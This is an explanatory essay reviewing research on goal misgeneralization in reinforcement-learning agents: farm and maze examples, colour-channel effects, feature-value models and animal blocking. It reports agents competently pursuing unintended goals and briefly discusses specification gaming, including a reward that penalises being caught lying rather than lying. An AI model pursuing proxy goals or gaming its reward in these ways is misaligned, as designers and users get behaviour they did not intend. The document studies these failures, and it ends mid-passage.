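# Which category a reward picks out: inductive biases in the object concepts of neural agents

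## What a reward leaves open

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to act in an environment. After it acts, the agent receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it learns to act in ways that earn higher rewards. The reward scores an outcome but doesn't describe it, so an agent rewarded for fetching certain objects can learn to seek a wider, narrower or different set of objects than its designers intended. Which set it learns to seek depends partly on its training and partly on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer one way of extending its experience over another when both fit that experience equally well.

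Suppose an agent in a farming game receives a reward of 1 each time it collects wheat, a carrot or a pumpkin. The training fields also contain bare soil, grey walls and a barn, but nothing else it can pick up. The agent learns to go straight to whatever is ripe. Its designers wanted it to collect crops, but wheat, carrots and pumpkins are also harvestable things (anything a player can gather from the landscape), plants, food, and yellow or orange objects. A category is a set of objects that a learner treats alike, and its extension is everything that falls in it, including objects the learner has never seen. These five categories have different extensions, but each fits every reward in training, so all five are candidate categories. They differ only in which new objects they include. In the table, "yes" marks an object that an agent seeking the category would collect.

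| Candidate category | Wild red berries | Grey ore | White cotton | Brown loaf of bread | Orange traffic cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Harvestable things | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Plants | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Food | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Yellow or orange objects | no | no | no | no | yes |

Crops and plants differ only on the berries, and plants and harvestable things differ only on the ore. The table also omits many candidate categories. None of the five objects appeared in training, so all 2⁵ = 32 patterns of taking and leaving them are consistent with it. Two of the missing rows are "edible plants", which would mean taking only the berries, and "wheat, carrots, pumpkins and nothing else", which would mean taking none of the five.

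### How a reward changes an agent

The agent's behaviour comes from its policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in the light of what the agent observes. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network. An image of the field goes in as numbers, the network combines these with its own adjustable numbers, the weights, and probabilities for the actions come out. The weights start out random, so at first the agent wanders. When it happens on a pumpkin and the reward arrives, an update changes the weights. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods, the update is:

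change in weights = step size × reward × gradient of log π(action | observation)

Here π(action | observation) is the probability that the policy gave to the action the agent took, and the gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. A positive reward therefore makes the action more likely the next time the agent sees something similar. Loosely speaking, it strengthens whatever part of the network's computation led to the action. The rule uses a view of the field, an action and a reward, and has no term for crops. Which later views count as similar depends on the network. If the numbers it computes from an image depend heavily on colour, a reward for an action taken on seeing a pumpkin will also make that action more likely when the agent sees a traffic cone.

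Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* at first described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. In November 2022 Turner withdrew that description as untrue in general, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The essay also makes a simpler argument that doesn't depend on either description. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, then any process that selects for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

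### Why more wheat does not help

An agent that perfectly seeks any one of the candidate categories can earn the same total reward as a perfect crop collector. In the training fields, the only members of each category are the wheat, the carrots and the pumpkins, so both agents can walk the same routes. Adding more fields of the same sort would not distinguish them, because they could still earn equal rewards.

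*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the condition in general form: training is ambiguous between two objectives when both have the same optimal policies in every training situation. The paper includes a short proof that this ambiguity can lead to failure. An agent that is good at pursuing the unintended objective everywhere behaves optimally for that objective in each training situation, and hence also for the intended one. A training process that selects only for performance may therefore produce this agent. In a situation where every optimal policy for the unintended objective is a very poor one for the intended objective, the agent will competently pursue the unintended objective and do badly at the intended one.

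In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues sort individual game levels in a similar way. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for an unintended "proxy" goal is also optimal for the true goal. However often the agent plays such a level, it never gets a training signal against pursuing the proxy optimally.

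A different kind of example does help. If the farm agent picked one buttercup and got no reward, that would be evidence against harvestable things, plants and yellow objects as the rewarded category. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found this effect in CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. In their training levels, the coin was always at the far right. Training on varied layouts made the agents good at crossing new levels, but when the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure.

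Too few such examples may leave the problem in place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale an agent's return, its total reward with later rewards counting for less, to lie between 0 and 1. They prove that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can pass as good enough. The proof shows that this can happen, but it doesn't model inductive bias, so it doesn't predict how often a real network would learn such a policy. Their remedy is to let an adversary choose the levels by searching for those where the agent's return falls furthest below the best achievable. Against a farm agent that sought orange things, the adversary would fill the fields with traffic cones. In theory the method rules out the failure, and in their experiments it reduced the failure without always removing it. But it needs a simulator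 that can produce cones and cotton, and a reward that is correct for both, so someone must already have decided whether cotton counts.

### Underspecification and goal misgeneralization

A problem is underspecified when many distinct solutions solve it equally well, as when a set of equations has more unknowns than independent equations. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply the term to training procedures that can return many different models with equally good scores on new data of the same kind as the training data. They trained models for vision, medical imaging, language and patient records, varying only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the other chance elements of a run. They then gave the models "stress tests", inputs built to probe a particular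 inductive bias. Models with matching scores on the ordinary data performed differently on these tests.

That spread suggests that the training data left the choice open, since we would expect data that favoured one wrong solution to make identically trained models go wrong in the same way. Models that all go wrong in the same way are weaker evidence that the data favoured their solution, because a strong inductive bias can also push every run in one direction. Langosco and colleagues found the same unintended behaviour across several random seeds, although their training data did not favour it over the intended behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) say that inductive biases and chance effects, such as the starting weights, both influence which of two equally good solutions a network reaches.

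To find out which solution an agent has learned, a researcher needs to test it on inputs unlike those in training, which is called an out-of-distribution test. The cotton and the cone would serve for the farm agent. Shah and colleagues distinguish an agent that simply breaks down on such a test from one that shows goal misgeneralization, which means that it competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation even though the feedback in training was correct. They examined an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. The agent got stuck when they turned its view upside down, but when they replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, it followed that bot skilfully and kept incurring penalties.

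The last condition sets it apart from specification gaming, in which the reward itself favours something the designer did not want. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design*, points out that a penalty for lying looks the same to a learner as a penalty for being caught lying. Every detected lie fits both descriptions. An undetected lie fits only the first, but a reward that depends on detection fails to penalise it.

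The learned goal need not match any one candidate either. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, agents earned reward by collecting apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Some agents trained in short episodes, when monsters were almost always present. This training was consistent with a range of goals, from "prefer shields while there are monsters" to "always prefer shields". In longer episodes, once the monsters were gone, these agents collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained in long episodes, but their behaviour fell between the two extremes. Similarly, a farm agent might collect every pumpkin, most of the cotton and a few cones.

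### The same problem in word learning

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described an earlier version of this problem. He imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker calls out "gavagai". The word could mean rabbit, animal, white thing or this particular rabbit, and the linguist can't tell which from one example. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) recounts how developmental psychologists took up the problem. Since children learn words from very few examples, the psychologists proposed that biases rule out most of the possible meanings in advance. One such bias makes a child assume that a new word names a whole object rather than a part of it. Another, the shape bias, makes the child extend the word to things of similar shape. These are inductive biases in the same sense as those of neural networks.

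Quine himself concluded, more radically, that there is no fact about which translation is right, a claim philosophers still dispute. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, one of his rival translations was "undetached rabbit-part". Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, so no pattern of assent and dissent can favour either reading. Asking whether the ear is "the same gavagai" as the foot does not help, because the native phrase for "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". The farm categories are a milder case, because a white cotton plant, which is a crop but isn't orange, would be enough to separate crops from orange things if the training fields had included one.

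### Feature, breadth and boundary

"What has the agent learned to collect?" combines three questions that need different evidence. The first is which feature guides the agent. Colour, shape and kind all correlated with reward on the farm, and a test in which they conflict shows which one the agent follows. For instance, maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line mostly chose a yellow gem over a red line. The second is how broad the category is. An agent guided by kind and indifferent to colour could collect only crops, all plants, or everything it can gather. In the table, each of these three categories contains the one before, but food and yellow or orange objects don't fit into that sequence. The third is whether the category's boundary lies where a person would draw it, since an agent can pick a sensible feature and breadth and still differ from people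 about mushrooms.

*Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) sorts categories by breadth into a superordinate level (furniture), a basic level (chair) and a subordinate level (kitchen chair). The basic level is the broadest at which members still share many attributes, have similar shapes and call for similar movements in use. Chairs look alike and people sit on them in much the same way, whereas a lamp and a table have little in common beyond being furniture. Rosch and colleagues explain the special place of the basic level by cue validity, the probability that an object belongs to a category given that it has a certain attribute. They add this up over all the category's attributes. Superordinate categories score low because their members share few attributes, and subordinate ones because a kitchen chair shares most of its attributes with other chairs.

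Wheat, carrot and pumpkin look like basic-level categories, and "crops" is superordinate to them. If so, the designers of the farm game are asking for a category whose members have little visible in common except a misleading colour. Not every human category fits into such a hierarchy. Rosch and colleagues left "food" out of their experiments because it cuts across too many other classifications. Additional examples cannot rule out a broad category that contains them all, but in Bayesian models of word learning a run of similar examples is evidence for a narrow meaning.

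The human boundary also varies from person to person. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) tested people inside and outside their fields of expertise. Within their own field, experts named objects at the subordinate level as often as at the basic level, and sorted them equally fast at both levels. Whether an agent's category matches "the human category" therefore depends on which people the agent is compared with.

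### Reading a category from choices

Researchers mostly infer a learned category from behaviour. Ritter and colleagues recommend proposing a property that the network might be using, predicting how it would then respond to certain items, and building those items. With agents, the items can be pairs of objects. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put two objects in a maze and count how often the agent reaches each one first, a choice that its training did not constrain.

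How many categories such evidence can rule out depends on the test objects. A farm agent that collects cotton is not seeking only food or only yellow and orange things, but it might be seeking crops, plants or harvestable things. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in CoinRun, where an agent that runs to the right might be heading for the tall wall at the end of the level. They needed further experiments to favour "move right" over "move to the wall". *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies the related task of working out a reward function from data such as demonstrations, and shows that several reward functions often fit equally well even with unlimited data. A consistent pattern of choices also does not reveal how the network produces it. Under the definition of a goal that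 Shah and colleagues use, the behaviour must fit the goal, but the network need not represent the goal internally.

An agent that collects the cotton and the berries but leaves the ore, the loaf and the cone has behaved as if it were seeking plants. We don't know whether it would also collect a mushroom, a plastic fern or a fallen log until we test it with those objects.

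## Maze agents trained to reach a yellow line

In the coin experiment, the agents confused an object with its location. Langosco and colleagues got a similar result in a maze, where agents that had always found cheese in the upper right corner kept running there after the researchers moved it. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues later used mazes of this kind to test their adversarial choice of levels.) Neither result shows which objects an agent treats as alike. To test that, Langosco and colleagues built a second maze task, in which agents could not rely on location and two visible features of the object conflicted.

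The mazes come from Procgen, a collection of simple video games with randomly generated levels. The agent earned a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line, which was placed at random each time. After 200 million steps of training, Langosco and colleagues put the agent in mazes that had no yellow line but contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but otherwise it usually went to the gem. It did so in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. They concluded that the agent had generalised by colour rather than shape. The training rewards fit both yellow objects and lines, so they call this goal misgeneralization only on the assumption that the designers wanted the agent to seek lines.

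The July 2022 conference version of the paper describes the behaviour in each experiment as consistent across "ten random seeds". A later version uses "multiple" instead of "ten".

### A smaller maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to repeat the experiment with the original code and noticed that the red line was often missing from the agent's input. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels but shrinks it to 64 × 64 before passing it to the network. The largest mazes have 25 × 25 squares, so each square is only two or three pixels wide after shrinking. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. Objects that weren't erased were reduced to one to four coloured pixels. The gem and the training line were also slightly different yellows,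 and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

For these reasons they describe the original preference for the gem as "relatively weak". If an agent's input contains only one object, walking to it doesn't show a preference between two. The yellow line must also have vanished from many training levels, and they suggest the agent may have learned a search routine for those cases, such as following the left-hand wall.

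The researchers then built a simpler version. Every maze had 5 × 5 squares and no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without stepping on the other. They redrew the line and the gem in eight pure colours, in which each pixel's red, green and blue values are either 0 or the maximum, 255. In the tests, reaching either object ended the episode. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. The first agent they trained on a yellow line chose the yellow gem over the red line, as in the original experiment.

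They tested each agent on the same 1,000 levels, none of them used in training, and measured its preference and capability. Preference is the share of levels in which the agent reached one object before the other. Capability is the average number of steps it took to reach either object. A trained agent needed about 4 steps and an agent moving at random needed about 96, so an agent with a low average was still navigating competently, whatever it was heading for.

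An agent walking to one object sometimes steps on the other by accident, so even an agent with a full preference scores below 100% on this measure. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured how often this happens by testing an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time. They therefore treat 80% as the score of an agent that seeks one object and ignores the other. A score well above 80% suggests that the agent is steering around the other object.

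### From colour to colour channels

They next trained 100 agents on the yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set both the network's starting weights and the mazes it trained on. When these agents faced a red line and a yellow gem, most of them strongly preferred the gem. Several showed no preference but still navigated well. So far this agrees with the 2022 result.

When they then replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents switched to the line, while others kept choosing the gem. An agent that had learned to seek yellow things should have behaved as before, since a green line is not yellow either. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their ability to navigate.

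Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how the network receives the picture. The input is three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. There is no yellow channel. Pure yellow is 255 in red and green and 0 in blue, so an agent can find a yellow line by its brightness in the red channel alone, the green channel alone, or both. An agent using any of these methods can earn every reward in training. The table shows which objects stand out from a black background in each channel.

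| Channel | Yellow line (training) | Red line | Green line | Blue line | Yellow gem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Green | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Blue | no | no | no | yes | no |

An agent that relies on the green channel can detect a yellow gem but not a red line, so it goes to the gem. If the line is green, the line and the gem are equally bright in that channel, and the line looks exactly like the one the agent trained on. An agent that relies on the red channel detects only the gem when the line is green, and both objects when the line is red. On this account, the agents that switched to the green line had learned to find the yellow line mainly through the green channel. A blue line differs from a yellow one in every channel, which may be why it disrupted some agents' behavior.

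If agents were free to use either channel, about as many should have chosen the red line as the green line, but far fewer did. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the backgrounds, because the colours in Procgen's maze textures are spread unevenly across the three channels, which can make a line easier to pick out in one channel than in another. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for the red and green lines were much more alike. Grey backgrounds also removed the difference, although more of those agents lost capability. The near-unanimous choice of the gem over the red line therefore seems to have depended partly on the background textures.

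The black-background agents also faced a choice between a red line and a green line. The two objects have the same shape and neither is yellow, so only the colour channels distinguish them. The agents split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both channels. Oddly, some of the agents that preferred the red line navigated less well in this test, while those that preferred the green line did not. The colour of the walls or the mouse may be responsible.

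If channels explain the choice between gem and line, an agent's choice between the two lines should predict it. Agents that prefer the green line to the red line are probably using the green channel, and a red line is invisible in that channel, so they should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with a linear regression across the agents and obtained an R² of 0.56, meaning that the preference between the lines accounts for 56% of the variation in the preference between gem and line. They call the relationship reasonably strong but weaker than they expected, and acknowledge that something else seems to be going on.

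Agent-8894, named after its random seed, illustrates what the regression leaves out. It preferred the green line to the red line, as an agent that uses the green channel should, but it also preferred the red line to the yellow gem. The researchers suggest that it may have learned the shape of a line, and that it favours green but gives more weight to shape. They did not establish how it worked.

Another result fits the account less well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. They expected no misgeneralization, because pure red occupies a single channel and the agents had no choice of channel to make. But when they tested these agents with a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each object. They have no explanation and leave the question to future research. In other tests, some of the same agents chose a red line over a green or blue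 one more than 80% of the time, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek wonder whether these agents treated green and blue lines as walls. A yellow line is also bright in the green channel, so a similar aversion might have turned some agents away from it, but the experiments do not show whether it did.

Unexplained results like these also occur outside this maze. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger studied a different simple environment and found that agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and that the choice between them was "often inexplicable". They suspect that subtle features of the environment influence this choice.

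### One agent in 512

Several agents in these tests behaved unlike all the others, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained a larger group to look for more outliers. They chose a white line on a black background because white is bright in all three color channels, which gives an agent more ways to find the line. They trained 512 agents that differed only in their random seed and ran each through 11 tests with different pairs of objects, using 1,000 levels per test.

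Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while navigating well. Agent-2875 markedly preferred purple lines, and did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Two agents trained on a white line did not prefer it to a yellow one. White and yellow differ only in the blue channel, so these two had apparently learned to ignore that channel. Agent-2505 had no colour preference and navigated well in every test.

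Ramanauskas and Şimşek used clustering and outlier-detection tools to look for such cases, and a search through 512 agents and 11 tests will always turn up some extreme scores. They dismiss one of their finds for this reason. Agent-6406 seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but all three preferences were so slight that they were almost certainly noise. Chance doesn't explain the strong preferences, though. With 1,000 levels per test, it moves a score by only a percentage point or two, so Agent-439 really did behave differently from the rest. It is much less certain how common such agents are, since the estimate rests on a single case.

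A small sample of training runs would usually miss rare behaviours. If one agent in 500 behaves unusually, a researcher who trains ten agents has a 98% chance of never seeing one. The researcher would miss even a behaviour found in one agent in ten about a third of the time. The ten seeds of the 2022 experiment were enough to show a common tendency, but not that every agent trained that way would share it.

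The maze agents are tiny by current standards, and the evidence on larger networks is mixed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs of language models, ten seeds at each of five sizes. Average accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, with only two outlier runs, both at the largest size. But two models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

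Out-of-distribution tests can show much larger differences. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small language-model-style networks on statements about the positions of cities, varying only the seed. The networks finished this training with nearly equal losses. Yang and Park then taught each network a new task, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on examples that mixed the two groups. The networks' best accuracies on the mixed examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Yang and Park traced the difference to the representations (the lists of numbers into which a network turns its inputs) that each network had formed in the earlier training. Training a poor network to imitate a good one's representations made it generalise better, but training it to imitate the good one's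 outputs did not.

They also swapped starting weights and data orders among ten of the runs, and found that a good result depended on the particular combination, not on either one alone. In the maze experiments the seed changed both the starting weights and the training levels, so we cannot tell whether Agent-439 preferred white gems because of the weights, the levels or both.

### Is it a preference for colour?

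An agent that had learned to seek yellow things would choose the yellow gem whatever the colour of the line, and an agent that had learned to seek lines would always choose the line. Many of the first 100 agents did neither, because they chose the gem when the line was red but chose the line when it was green. "The agent prefers colour to shape" accurately describes their choices in the first test but wrongly predicts their choices in the second.

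A green-channel agent is better described as seeking things that are bright in the green channel. This category includes green, yellow, cyan and white objects and leaves out red, blue and purple ones. English has no word for it, and a designer who thinks in terms of yellow and red is unlikely to test for it. On the imaginary farm, an agent that sought whatever was bright in the red channel would collect the white cotton as well as the orange cone. If its designers tested only the cotton, they might conclude that it had learned to seek crops regardless of colour.

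The channel explanation still leaves a role for shape. The green line and the yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that used only that channel and ignored shape would pick each about equally often. Agents that consistently picked the line must have used some other difference between the two, most obviously shape, although the objects may also differ in how many pixels they cover. These agents seem to have learned something about lines, but a test with a red line could not reveal it because the red line was missing from the green channel.

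The 2022 preference is partly an artefact of how computers store colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek compare it to music, where a person who hears C and E together does not mistake them for a D. The agents similarly receive yellow as separate red and green components, whereas people see a single colour and can't tell a pure yellow light from a suitable mixture of red and green light. Human colour categories also depend on an encoding, which the eye carries out. The agents' encoding is unusual mainly because its parts are available separately, so training can attach a reward to one of them.

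Other work suggests that how colour is encoded can affect what a network treats as an object. *Leveraging Color Channel Independence for Improved Unsupervised Object Detection* (2024) describes networks that learn without labels to divide a picture into objects by reproducing it. When they had to reproduce simple scenes as hue, saturation and brightness instead of red, green and blue, they grouped areas of the picture rather than objects. Retraining the maze agents on pictures encoded by hue, where yellow has its own value, would test the maze result directly. If the preference for the green line disappeared, that would be strong evidence for the channel account. At present the account rests on the agents' choices, and much of the variation in those choices remains unexplained.

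Ramanauskas and Şimşek are cautious about how far their findings extend. Real-world images rarely contain colours that occupy only one or two channels, and the simplified maze may be too uniform for an agent to learn any meaningful generalisation from it. They expect agents with more complex vision to have a real preference between colour and shape, even if the Procgen agents did not. They also warn that an explanation of one trained network may not hold if the network is retrained with another seed. The preference can differ even among simple maze agents, as those that Brown and Young trained on other colours and shapes tended to follow shape more than colour.

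## Maze agents trained on one object and then another

Brown and Young trained maze agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, then trained copies of those agents to reach another. This design adds the effect of earlier learning, which the yellow-line experiments left out. An agent that already seeks red diamonds and is now rewarded for reaching red crosses can keep seeking red, start seeking crosses, or do some of each, and the new rewards fit all of these. Brown and Young found that earlier training affects the outcome, and their short mathematical model predicts much of it from the list of training objects.

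The mazes have 8 × 8 squares, and each square is a wall with probability 0.2. Reaching the goal object gives a reward of 1, every other step gives a reward of −0.1, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Each square takes up 16 × 16 pixels of the agent's input, so an object cannot shrink to a few coloured dots as the yellow line sometimes did. The goal is a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring in black, red or blue, which makes 12 possible goals. The walls are also black. The policy is a convolutional network, which scans an image with many small filters. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts its 4.8 million weights.

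Brown and Young trained twelve agents, one for each goal, for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red or black goals. They skipped blue goals in this second stage because red and blue each occupy one colour channel, so the results should mirror each other. This produced 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. They trained another 190 agents to study distractors, which are objects that appear in the maze but do not affect the reward, for a total of 298.

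The pairs of objects in the test mazes included one colour, green, and two shapes, a solid circle and a hollow diamond, that had never belonged to a goal. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects, and so 276 pairs. Each agent ran through 100 mazes for every pair, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, if any.

### One score per object

An agent's choices in these tests could easily have gone round in circles, with the agent preferring a red cross to a blue ring, the ring to a black plus sign, and the plus sign to the red cross. To check for this, Brown and Young gave each object a score, much as chess federations rate players, and assumed that the difference between two scores sets the odds:

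probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences, so scores would predict poorly for an agent with many such cycles. For each agent, the researchers fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the remaining quarter, repeating this until they had predicted every pair. Excluding near-ties, in which the agent's rates for the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Each agent's clear preferences were thus mostly consistent with a single ranking, though each agent had its own.

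To see what the rankings depended on, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that shared a feature. In agents trained in one stage, shape generally affected the rankings more than colour did. They attribute this preference for shape to the convolutional network, since other researchers have found the same preference in such networks trained on photographs.

The preference varied between agents. The agent trained on a red cross strongly favoured crosses over red things, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly favoured red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. The cross shape had the most influence of any feature, and the colour black had the least. Agents with black goals relied on shape, presumably because an agent that headed for anything black would walk into walls.

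### What survives a second stage

The second stage of training often added to what the agent had learned in the first instead of replacing it. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross came to value crosses, but it kept strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds. Across all the two-stage agents, Brown and Young compared training sequences that differed only in one feature of the first goal. Agents whose first goal had the feature valued it far more at the end of training than agents whose first goal had a different one. Agents with more varied training also pursued more of the test objects, although a typical agent still ignored most of them.

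The results were different when the two goals shared a feature. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Crosses were the easiest feature for these agents to learn, but earlier training on red still limited how much the agent learned about them. On average across all the two-stage agents, a shared feature also gained value, and the new feature paired with it gained much less than usual.

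The order of training therefore matters when the goals share a feature. Agents often valued crosses much less if the cross came second. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common. On the imaginary farm, an agent that had learned to find pumpkins by their orange colour could find carrots the same way and learn little about what a carrot looks like.

### Adding up the features

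Brown and Young's model replaces the 4.8 million weights with ten numbers. They call the method latent policy gradients because the ten numbers are latent (not directly observed) and follow a gradient towards higher reward, as a policy does in training.

The model describes an object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and zeros elsewhere. If w is the list of ten latent numbers, the value of an object is

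value = φ · Sw

The 10 × 10 saliency matrix S controls how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how much training on one feature changes the value of another. Multiplying w by S gives a value for every feature, and φ selects the two that the object has, so the value of a red cross is the value of red plus the value of cross. The model turns these values into choices in the same way as the scores above, and reaching nothing has a value of zero.

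To simulate a training stage, the model changes w in small steps that raise the probability p of reaching the goal. It also includes a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, with a weight τ, to allow for agents that do not reach their goal every time. When there is no distractor, each step is

change in w = (1 − τ × value of goal) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ

The last term, Sᵀφ, is a direction that depends only on the goal's features, so throughout the stage w moves along a straight line. The first factor shrinks to zero when the goal's value reaches 1/τ, and the movement stops there. Brown and Young solve for the end point:

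new w = old w + (target − current value of goal) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² × Sᵀφ

where the target is 1/τ and ‖Sᵀφ‖² is the squared length of the direction.

Geometrically, this equation describes a projection. All the settings of w that give the goal its target value form a flat surface, which would be a plane if w had three entries instead of ten. Training moves w to the nearest point on that surface. A second stage then moves w to the nearest point on the surface for the new goal. This changes w no more than the new goal requires, so anything learned in the first stage that has no bearing on the new goal stays in place. This is how the model accounts for the persistence of old values.

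When the maze contains a distractor, each step also pushes w away from the distractor's features, and the push is larger if the agent is likely to go to the distractor. A distractor can therefore reduce the value of a feature, which training on a goal alone normally doesn't do.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that every value starts at zero, the target is 4, and there is no spillover between features. Each shape has a strength of 3 and each colour a strength of 1. (In the model, these strengths are the diagonal entries of the matrix SSᵀ.) Training then raises the goal's value from its current level to the target, and the goal's two features divide the increase in proportion to their strengths.

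| Training | Value of cross | Value of red | Value of black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 3.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Black cross only | 3 | 0 | 1 |

A red cross starts at 0, so the gap is 4, of which "cross" receives 3 and "red" receives 1. A blue cross is now worth 3 and a red ring 1. When the agent goes to one of these, it chooses the blue cross with probability 1 / (1 + e^−2), or about 0.88.

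If training continues on a black cross, the agent already values it at 3 because of its shape. That is only 1 short of the reward, so cross gains 0.75 and black gains 0.25. An agent trained only on the black cross would have given black a value of 1, so the earlier training reduces what the agent learns about black by three quarters. Red keeps its value of 1 because no red object appeared in the second stage.

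The example also reproduces the effect of order. An agent that trains on a red diamond and then a red cross ends up with a value of 3 for diamond and 2.25 for cross, and reversing the stages swaps the two values. If the goals share no feature, as with a red cross and a blue ring, the second goal's value starts from zero, and both goals end up with a value of 4 in either order.

After training on the red cross, an agent like this goes to red crosses most readily, to other crosses a little less readily, and to other red things less readily still, so it does not quite follow any one category. The strengths of the features determine where it falls between the two extremes, "crosses" and "red things".

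### The fitted strengths

Brown and Young used the choices of all 298 agents to estimate 57 numbers, which make up S, τ and a common starting value for w. They estimated τ at 0.698, which puts the target at 1.43. At that value, an agent reaches its goal about 81% of the time. The table gives the fitted strengths of the features that belonged to training goals.

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
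| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus sign | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

The ranking explains why the agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things, since red is stronger than diamond. It also gives a rough estimate of how much red should interfere with learning about crosses. If we ignore spillover and assume that values start at zero, training on a red diamond gives red 4.5 / (4.5 + 3.5), or 56%, of the target value. That leaves 44% to be learned when the agent trains on a red cross, so cross should gain 44% of the value it would have gained without the first stage.

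The rest of the matrix describes spillover, some of which does not follow the names of the shapes. According to the fitted numbers, training on a solid diamond raises the value of solid circles but has almost no effect on hollow diamonds. Training on a ring, which is a hollow circle, raises the value of hollow diamonds more than that of solid circles. The agents seem to have sorted these shapes partly by whether they were filled in, whereas someone who asked an agent for diamonds would probably expect it to accept a hollow one.

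### Blocking in rats

Animals can fail to learn about a new signal when a familiar one already predicts the outcome, an effect psychologists call blocking. Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, demonstrated it with rats that pressed a bar for food. Occasionally a three-minute signal came on and ended with a shock, and a rat that had learned to fear the signal pressed less while it lasted. Kamin measured this fear by dividing the number of presses during the signal by the total for the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means that the signal had no effect, and 0 means that the rat stopped pressing during the signal.

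Kamin gave one group of rats eight shocks, each after a noise and a light together. When he later turned on the light alone, their ratio was 0.05, so they had learned to fear it. A second group first received 16 shocks after the noise alone, then the same eight shocks after the noise and light together. Their ratio for the light was 0.45, close to the 0.44 of rats that had received 24 shocks after the noise and none after the light. The second group had therefore learned practically nothing about the light from the eight pairings.

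Kamin suggested that rats trained on the noise did not learn about the light because the noise already predicted the shock, making the light redundant. He had first suspected that they did not notice the light, but 106 of 153 rats pressed more when the light first accompanied the noise, so most had evidently registered the change.

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a model that turned this idea into an equation. *How common is a common error term?* gives it as

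ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

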